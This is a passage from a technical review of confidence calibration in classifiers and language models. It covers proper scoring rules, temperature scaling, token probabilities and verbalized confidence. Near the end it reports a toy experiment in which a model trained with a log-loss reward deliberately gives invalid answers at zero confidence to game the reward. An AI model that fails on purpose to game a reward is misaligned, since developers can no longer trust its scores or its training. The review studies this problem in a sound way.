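Statisticians have a standard protection against such strategies. A scoring rule gives a forecast a score once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. The log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the average of

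(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Forecasts of 50% and 90% both score 0.25.

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, where refinement measures the uncertainty that remains once the forecast is known. The two forecasters from the first section work in a town where it rains on 70% of days. The one who always says 70% scores 0.21, all of it refinement. The one who says 60% before wet days and 55% before dry ones scores about 0.203, all of it calibration. Replacing 60% with 100% and 55% with 0% would bring the second forecaster's score to zero, but relabelling cannot improve the first forecaster's score.

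Chidambaram and Ge tested the constant strategy on their vision transformer, using 10,000 images to fit each correction and 40,000 to test it. Accuracy was 85.1% in all three cases.

| Correction | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Always report the average accuracy | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

The constant's ECE is more than ten times lower than temperature scaling's, but it does worse on both proper scores. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that reported mainly ECE and accuracy, including Guo and colleagues' paper, which has its log-loss results in an appendix. Chidambaram and Ge don't doubt the papers' findings, but they recommend always reporting a proper score as well.

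A proper score can't completely replace ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy and can't be perfect unless accuracy is. A more accurate model can therefore have a better Brier score but worse calibration. This problem mostly disappears when researchers compare one model before and after a correction like temperature scaling, which can't improve refinement, so any gain in the score must come from calibration.

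### What a single temperature can and cannot do

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace temperature scaling back to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. They prove that raising the temperature always spreads out a classifier's probabilities for a given input, by essentially any reasonable measure. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the predicted class, so any more flexible method must be nonlinear or risk changing some predictions.

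Fitting the temperature T is also easy, because the log loss has a single minimum as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the procedure pushes every confidence towards 100%. This is dangerous when the held-out set is simply too small to include a mistake. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, but that would also prevent the correction of underconfident models such as ConvNeXt.

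Temperature scaling never changes which class a classifier predicts, so it can't correct every calibration error. It could not repair the second weather forecaster, because it can't turn a 55% chance of rain into a chance below 50%. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single parameter can be too few even in a textbook case. If the inputs of two classes follow bell curves with different spreads, the ideal correction of a simple classifier's logit z has the form az² + bz + c, while temperature scaling allows only bz.

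A revived form of matrix scaling uses penalties to keep its extra parameters small when held-out data are scarce. In 1,365 experiments on tabular data, it beat every other method on log loss, while temperature scaling did not differ significantly from no correction. On deep image networks, its advantage was often tiny. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, it reduced log loss by 0.608, compared with 0.602 for temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro still recommend temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers, whose accuracy could suffer most from changed answers. That seems reasonable for images, but the tabular results are a good reason to test both.

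Temperature scaling has a more serious limit when classes overlap. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) studies classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. If some inputs are equally likely to belong to either of two classes out of 100, the right output is 50% for each of the two, but such a classifier gives almost all the probability to one. Raising the temperature spreads probability evenly over the 99 other classes, so the output approaches 1% for every class. The paper proves that even the ideal temperature leaves such classifiers little better than guessing when there are many classes. Changing the training can help, for instance by using blends of two examples and their labels.

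Human disagreement creates a related problem. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the most widely deployed correction of its kind, but points out that it assumes one correct label per input. If 60% of people see a cat in a blurred picture and 40% see a dog, a held-out set labelled by majority vote records only "cat". Fitting T to such labels rewards the classifier for being more confident than people are.

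A temperature fitted on familiar images can make calibration worse under severe distribution shift, which the section on deep ensembles covers. The proofs about spread also don't extend to whole texts from language models, because those models apply the temperature one token at a time.

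## Token probabilities of language models as confidence

A language model's softmax probabilities apply only to the next token, but an answer may be many tokens long. To get a confidence score for the whole answer, researchers either restrict the answer to one token or combine the probabilities of several tokens.

### From the next token to an answer

Multiple-choice questions let a model answer with one token. Researchers show the model a question with lettered options, end the prompt where the letter should come, and apply softmax to the logits of A, B, C and D alone. If these are 2, 4, 1 and 0, the confidence in B is 83%. This only compares the four options, so the confidence would still be 83% if the model's most likely next token were "The".

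One confidence score for a free-form answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. As in the "Paris" example in the first section, this product understates the model's confidence when the answer's probability is split among several wordings.

Rewording can even change which answer looks best. Suppose a right answer has three wordings with 20% each, and a wrong answer has one wording with 40%. The likeliest text is wrong, although the right answer has 60% in total. The remedy is to add up all the texts that mean the same:

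confidence in answer k = sum of p(z | x) over all texts z that answer question x with k,

where p(z | x) is the probability of the text z after the question x. Nobody can list every such text, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. They took the share of the largest group as the confidence.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the problem by having the model judge its own answer. They gave it the question, an answer it had produced earlier, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", turning an open question back into a choice between two letters. They used the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True), as the confidence.

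### Early results, 2020 to 2023

The models in the first systematic tests were still classifiers. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) studied BERT and RoBERTa, which learn from large amounts of text and are then fine-tuned on a fixed list of labels. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which of four continuations of a sentence is most plausible. For each task, Desai and Durrett fitted a temperature on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The table shows RoBERTa's results on new data from that source and from other sources.

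| Task | Test data | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | Best temperature for the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it follow? | same source | 1.9% | 0.8% | 1.16 |
| Does it follow? | elsewhere | 3.6% | 1.5% | 1.25 |
| Same meaning? | same source | 2.3% | 0.9% | 1.39 |
| Same meaning? | elsewhere | 9.6% | 7.9% | 2.79 |
| Best continuation | same source | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.10 |
| Best continuation | elsewhere | 11.9% | 11.2% | 2.77 |

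Pretraining on text seems to have helped. On two of the three tasks, RoBERTa was better calibrated on familiar data than much smaller networks that had not been pretrained. The correction did little for two of the three unfamiliar datasets because they needed a temperature of almost 2.8 (last column), while the familiar data had given temperatures between 1.1 and 1.4. Label smoothing, which trains a classifier to give the correct label a probability of 90% instead of 100%, cut RoBERTa's calibration error on the unfamiliar continuations to 2.1% but raised it on the familiar ones from 1.8% to 8.8%.

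Kadavath and colleagues cite classifier research by Desai and Durrett, Guo and colleagues, and Hendrycks and Gimpel. They worked mainly with Anthropic's base models, which ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On lettered multiple-choice questions, the largest models were well calibrated, even when the questions were designed to attract common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples. It was worse when the model had to write out the text of its chosen option, as expected from the rewording problem.

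Two variations tested whether this ability went beyond comparing options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and calibration considerably, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Giving it twenty solved examples did not fix this. Asking whether a single proposed answer was true or false worked much better. When the proposed answers were a mix of correct answers and randomly chosen wrong ones, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

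Judging its own answers was harder for the model. The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, missing words in passages, school maths problems and programming tasks. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but with 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its sampled answers for comparison also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers. Answers with P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the average answer, and this advantage grew with model size.

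The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". For each question, they sampled 30 answers, used the share that were correct as the target, and trained an extra output to predict it. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing questions the 52-billion-parameter model usually got right from those it usually got wrong.

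| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths (never in training) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ranking carried over to new tasks to some extent, but calibration mostly did not. When the task was to fill in missing words, the trivia-trained model predicted failure on almost every question. The scores did respond sensibly to extra information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

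P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, the researchers trained two models of equal size on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right, but only by about 6 points. P(IK) therefore seems to reflect mostly general difficulty, which matters for the question of self-knowledge, discussed in a later section.

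OpenAI's 2023 calibration plots for GPT-4 showed that post-training harmed its calibration, as the first section described, but a newer model can still be better calibrated than an older one. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar probabilities. Higher accuracy also limits how miscalibrated an overconfident model can be, because a model that is 100% confident in every answer has a calibration error equal to its error rate.

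### Why pretraining favours calibration

As the first section argued, pretraining should remove any gap between confidence and accuracy that the model can easily correct, because correcting it lowers the training loss. On yes-or-no questions, for example, lowering confidence from 70% to match an accuracy of 60% cuts the average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. This argument applies directly to single tokens, but it is less obvious why it should apply to meanings.

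Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no rule of the form "where confidence is 70%, change it to 60%" would lower its loss. They then assume that after pretraining, no rule the model could easily have learned would still lower the loss. A proof for a related but simpler setting supports this assumption but does not establish it for language models.

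How easily a model can learn a rule depends on the order in which it produces text. To make all "Paris" answers slightly less likely, a model has to change the probability of the first token, before it has settled on a wording. The researchers prove that a small addition to the network can do this if the network can already compute, at each point in the text, how likely it is to end up with its favoured answer. The network has to predict this well, but its favoured answer doesn't have to be correct.

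This condition can be tested without an answer key. Using Qwen2.5 base models and school maths problems, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. The better the add-on's predictions, the better calibrated the model tended to be.

The same condition explains the harm from step-by-step reasoning. Before a model has worked through a maths problem, it usually can't predict its final answer. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on maths. On the school problems, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right but made up well below 100% of the samples.

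Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated over meanings as large ones, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The difference may arise because small models are worse at handling the lettered format. Nakkiran and colleagues also offer a reason why base models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, but developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse, as in the CIFAR-100 run described in the previous section.

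### What post-training changes

Reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not reward accurate probabilities. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the better one is right 60% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that gives the better answer with probability p earns

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)

on average, which is highest at p = 1. The log loss would be lowest at p = 0.6. In practice, developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point, so it stops short of certainty, but the pressure is towards overconfidence.

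Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained on examples of good responses, and a version further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to favour the one that people preferred. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the explanation above, because training on examples still uses the log loss and DPO does not. The 2023 study described in the first section found instead that training on examples did most of the harm to calibration. Both results could hold, because the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and a set of example responses may be quite unlike the test questions.

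*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted the hidden states at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B into probabilities for A to D, before and after post-training, to find where in the network the change happens. When both versions chose the same answer, their predictions were nearly the same at each layer, and the post-trained version was just more confident at the end. When they disagreed, their predictions diverged sharply at one of the middle layers. Post-training thus raised the confidence of some answers and changed the computation behind others. A temperature can directly undo only the higher confidence.

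### Temperature scaling on language models

Kadavath and colleagues were the first to try correcting a post-trained model's calibration with a temperature. They found that Anthropic's assistant looked badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that dividing its logits by 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no temperature could correct.

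Temperature scaling still works well on newer models when developers have labelled questions of the right kind. Luo and colleagues measured the ECE of post-trained models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Fitting a temperature on labels cut the ECE from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 23.8% to 5.2% for Gemma 3 27B. The improvement for Qwen2.5 14B was also large, but its size is uncertain because the paper gives two different values for the ECE before scaling.

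Because labels are expensive, Luo and colleagues used the base model as a reference instead. They chose the temperature that brought the post-trained model's final probabilities, and the pattern of its confidence across layers, closest to those of the base model. This gave an ECE of 2.9% for Llama and 5.2% for Gemma, close to the results with labels. The method needs the base model and its internal states, which are available only to a model's developers and to users of open models. The idea came from a 2025 paper co-written by Yixuan Li, who also co-wrote the ODIN and energy score papers. The temperature formula comes from Guo and colleagues.

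A temperature fitted on one kind of question often fails on another. Jin, Wang and colleagues tested four open models on multiple-choice questions from several exams in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026). They fitted the temperature either on general instructions and responses or on questions like those in the test. The table gives ECE as a fraction, and its last column shows results for their own training method, described below.

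| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature from general instructions | Temperature from similar questions | New training method, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

Two of the four models ended up worse with the temperature from general instructions than with no correction. One reason is that the right temperature depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model is 90% confident on two sets of yes-or-no questions and gets 90% right on one set but 60% on the other. The easy set needs no correction, while the hard set needs a temperature of about 5.4. Using 5.4 on the easy set would lower the model's confidence to 60%, although it gets 90% of those questions right.

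Jin and colleagues suggest three contributing causes. A single number may be too crude, the model's fixed weights may rule out a temperature that suits all tasks, and the fit may pick up peculiarities of the labelled data. Their experiment can't separate these causes, and it changes the answer format along with the subject, since the general instructions call for free text and the tests for a letter. Some temperatures do transfer, at least between similar tasks, as with the assistant that needed 2.5 on three evaluations.

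Their own method changes the model during fine-tuning instead of correcting it afterwards. It also learns a separate temperature and shift for each token in the vocabulary, chosen to spread the model's probabilities more evenly on held-out inputs while requiring that the weights still fit the training data. On general instructions, this reduced the calibration error for all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. When the researchers trained on one set of factual questions and tested free-form answers on another, the average calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.067. When similar labelled questions were available, the ordinary temperature had a much lower error on Llama, at 0.022 against 0.175. Training for calibration is therefore mainly useful to developers who can't predict what users will ask.

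### Sampling, reasoning and access in 2026

An image classifier gives the same answer every time, but a language model usually samples its answers and may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore separate confidence in one particular response from the chance that the model solves the question at all. For a confidence s, a success rate μ and a result c that is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, they show that

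average of (s − μ)² = expected average of (s − c)² − average variance of c.

If a model solves a question in seven attempts out of ten, a confidence of 0.7 matches its success rate, so the left side is zero. The ordinary Brier score for a single response still averages 0.21, entirely because of chance in the sampling. Yang and colleagues present the success rate as a new target for calibration, but P(IK) was trained to predict the same quantity.

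The distinction matters when a model will get several attempts at a problem. Yang and colleagues predicted how often the open models Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b would solve a maths problem at least once in 64 attempts. They trained a simple predictor of the success rate on the models' hidden states. For Qwen3, its mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.154 for a forecast based on whether one sampled response was right. The results for the other two models were similar.

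Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, make token probabilities harder to interpret. Suppose such a model concludes 42 in 60% of its attempts. Once its working has reached 42, the probability of the token "42" in the final answer may be 99%. That number measures how reliably the model copies its conclusion and doesn't account for the 40% of attempts that don't conclude 42.

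Users of commercial models often can't get token probabilities. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, support for particular settings can differ between models, especially newer reasoning models. The following details come from users' posts on OpenAI's developer forum, not from company policy, and concern the GPT-5 generation, which newer models have since replaced. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user got logprobs from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but not when also requesting output in a fixed format. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI had not offered them for any reasoning model since o1-preview.

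Outsiders can compute confidence from token probabilities for models with downloadable weights. For closed models that don't expose logprobs, they have to sample many answers or ask the model to state its confidence.

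## Confidence stated in words

A language model can also state its confidence as part of its answer, for example by writing "Paris, 90% confident". Researchers call this verbalized confidence. Unlike token probabilities, it is visible to ordinary users. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer, so it may not match the model's token probabilities or accuracy.

### Calibration as part of honesty

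Researchers working on honest AI took up calibration in 2021. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed standards for AI systems that make statements to people. They called a system truthful if its statements were true, and honest if its statements matched its beliefs. They preferred truthfulness as the standard because people can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a machine to believe something. Their main proposal was a rule against "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as too likely to be false.

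That rule catches only probability estimates that are clearly wrong, so Evans and colleagues suggested that evaluators also test calibration. But they pointed out that a calibrated system can still deceive people. Suppose a system assigns 90% to nine plainly true statements and one plainly false one. Nine of the ten are true, so the system is perfectly calibrated, but it badly misleads people about the false one, which it could have picked to deceive them. Evans and colleagues compare this to a person who wins trust by being scrupulously truthful and then tells one high-stakes lie.

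### Training GPT-3 to give a confidence

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a language model to state its confidence in words. The paper presents calibrated confidence as one component of honesty. It draws on both calibration and out-of-distribution detection research, taking its definition of calibration from Guo and colleagues and citing the Outlier Exposure paper for its measure of calibration error. Dan Hendrycks and Paul Christiano commented on the paper.

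In "Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths there differ greatly from people's, so the model could not succeed by imitating human expressions of doubt. They sorted the questions into types, for instance by dividing addition and subtraction questions by number of digits. For each type they collected GPT-3's answers to 100 questions and used the share it got right as the training label for all 100. In one example, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to the nearest hundred, 57,400, but the label is "Confidence: 19%" because it got only 19% of the questions of that type right. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 such examples.

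"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" tested its fine-tuned GPT-3 on two new kinds of question. Some had several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these and 21% on the training questions, so to stay calibrated, the model had to be more confident on these unfamiliar questions than on the training ones. The others involved multiplication and division and were slightly harder than the training questions.

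The table compares verbalized confidence with three alternatives. The first is the answer's token probability, without further training. The second is the probability of the token "True" after the answer, which the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict. The third is the constant that scored best on the training questions. Both measures are in percent, and lower is better. The calibration error is ECE with groups of equal size.

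| Method | Several right answers: Brier score | Several right answers: calibration error | Multiply and divide: Brier score | Multiply and divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer's token probability | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Verbalized confidence was clearly the best method on questions with several right answers, though it was still underconfident. On multiplication and division, it had the worst calibration error of the four methods, and its Brier score was no better than the constant baseline's. Lin and colleagues conclude that it generalized reasonably well to both sets, but only the first result gives much support for that.

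GPT-3's stated confidence and its token probabilities did well on different questions, so it was not simply copying those probabilities into words. It also did more than follow an obvious rule such as "large numbers are hard", because a simple classifier that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format did worse, though only slightly on questions with several right answers. With 50 examples in the prompt and no extra training, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the trained version, which suggests that it already had much of the information it needed. In a version that used words for confidence, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than "low" and "high".

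### Asking instead of training

Training may not be necessary. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted five post-trained models to give an answer and the probability that it was right. They compared this probability with output consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. They used samples because many closed models did not offer token probabilities, so the paper compares stated confidence with token probabilities only indirectly. The table gives ECE for the best model overall and the weakest closed model. In the last column, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most probable one.

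| Model | Questions | Output consistency | Verbalized, one guess | Verbalized, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | Science exams | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | Common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | Trivia | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1 | Science exams | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1 | Common misconceptions | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

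Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, with a stated confidence for each, cut its calibration error by about half or more on trivia and misconceptions and by three quarters on science questions. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident after considering why they might be wrong. Having the model explain its reasoning first did not help.

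The gain was mostly in calibration, not discrimination. Tian and colleagues measured discrimination by averaging a model's accuracy as it drops more and more of its least confident answers. On trivia and science questions, GPT-4 scored about the same with either method. Claude 1 scored clearly lower with verbalized confidence, falling from 0.786 to 0.667 on science questions.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that verbalized confidence was often too high, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated. This is compatible with the results of Tian and colleagues, who measured improvement over a poor baseline. If a model is right 70% of the time, its samples agree 98% of the time, and its stated confidence averages 84%, verbalized confidence halves the gap between confidence and accuracy from 28 points to 14, but the model is still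 overconfident. The method of asking also matters. GPT-4's error on science questions was more than three times higher with one guess than with four. The task matters too. Tian and colleagues tested only short factual questions, and *Enhancing Confidence Expression in Large Language Models Through Learning from Past Experience* (2024) reports that this kind of prompting works poorly on problems that need a lot of reasoning.

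### Newer models and hard questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered the study, committing to their analyses in advance. On average the models gave 88% confidence and got 79% of answers right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, and when judging whether given answers were made up. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

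Questions from different tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which only difficulty changes. A model gets a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and estimates the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables supply the true probability. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. The true probability therefore rose by 82 percentage points between the two ranges, while the models' confidence rose by only 46.

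Psychologists have long known that people tend to be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, and they call this the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, so it needs no special explanation such as vanity. Because of this effect, a single figure for a model's overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the test questions are.

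The five reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six ordinary chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150, and the correlation between their confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. But the chat group included small and older models, such as Claude Haiku 3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. About 91% of the chat models' confidence figures were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

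The researchers also compared verbalized confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Verbalized confidence was often slightly better calibrated, and token probabilities tended to be higher. The researchers warn that the models had reasoned before answering, which distorts token probabilities as described in the previous section.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 more recent models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The measure is the Brier score. A model that guesses at random among four options and always gives 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

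| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence. The best models have lower Brier scores partly because they were right far more often, but accuracy can't explain the whole result. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, and a model with that accuracy that always gave 82.7% confidence would score about 0.143. Gemini's score was lower, so its confidence must have helped to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation,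 scored worst in the test, behind the older Gemini 2.5 models, so a newer model is not necessarily better calibrated.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for that is thin at the top of the table, where the two leading models have the same score to three decimals. On the unknowable questions, the strong models usually gave 25% but were right much more often than that. They were therefore underconfident, which is the safer mistake for most uses.

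### The same confidence for different answers

A model can be well calibrated across many questions and still give a confidence that has little to do with the particular answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models, from 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. Robustness measures whether the confidence in an answer stays the same when the instructions are reworded, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and 1 means no change. Sensitivity measures how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, and 0 means it differs equally in both cases. The table shows averages over the eleven models for science questions and for PopQA, a set of factual questions about often obscure subjects.

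| Method | ECE, science | ECE, PopQA | Robustness, science | Sensitivity, science | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Answer's token probabilities | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| P(IK) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Verbalized confidence seemed robust because it hardly changed when the researchers reworded the instructions, but it also hardly changed when the answer did. For example, if a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" in one sample and "Sydney" in another, a sensitivity to the answer near zero means that it gives both about the same confidence, though at most one can be right. P(IK) was the best calibrated of the four but had no sensitivity at all, because it depends only on the question.

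Xia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated estimator that uses only the difficulty of each question and ignores the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, so it would score well on both standard measures. An estimate of difficulty is enough for deciding which questions to send to a person, but useless for choosing between two candidate answers to the same question.

These results also limit the conclusion of Tian and colleagues, because verbalized confidence had a larger calibration error here than the answer's token probabilities on both sets of questions. One possible reason is that splitting probability among several wordings of an answer lowers token-based confidence, which happens to help calibration on questions that models mostly get wrong. The prompt rewordings were also mild. Asking for four guesses instead of one alters the prompt much more, and it changed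 GPT-4's calibration a great deal.

### Correcting or training the number

A company can correct verbalized confidence without access to the model's internals, much as temperature scaling corrects a classifier. Companies usually test a model on labelled questions before using it, and *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) presents a method that uses those questions. For each new question, the method finds the most similar labelled questions and checks how often the model got them right. A small classifier combines this record with the model's verbalized confidence, or with other uncertainty scores, to predict whether the new answer is right. Its predictions consistently beat the original scores across several datasets and models, though the best type of classifier varied by task. Like temperature scaling, the method depends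 on labelled questions that resemble the ones users will ask.

Developers can also train the model itself. Lin and colleagues had used ordinary training on examples because it was easier, but considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed such a method. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

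reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 100% confidence earns an average reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, while stating 60% earns 0.36, the maximum. In general, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance p, and it is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model still earns more when its answers are more likely to be right. Under the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so training does nothing to make that confidence accurate.

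The choice of scoring rule matters more here than when researchers only measure calibration. The log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this creates an incentive to fail on purpose. If the log loss replaces the Brier penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% scores about 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0.

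Damani and colleagues observed this in a toy task where the model had to choose an option and could also give an invalid one. With the log loss, the model soon gave the invalid option with zero confidence almost every time, so its ECE was 0.00 and its accuracy was 0. With the Brier penalty, it kept making real guesses, with an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. The toy task confirms the theory, but choosing from a short list is much simpler than answering open questions, as a chatbot does.

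The method requires someone to be able to check each answer, which is easy in mathematics and hard for advice or forecasts about the distant future. The reward also weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% increases the average reward by only 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With the ordinary reward, each improvement adds 0.1. A later section covers rewards that let the model decline to answer, which change the incentives differently.

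### Whether readers use it

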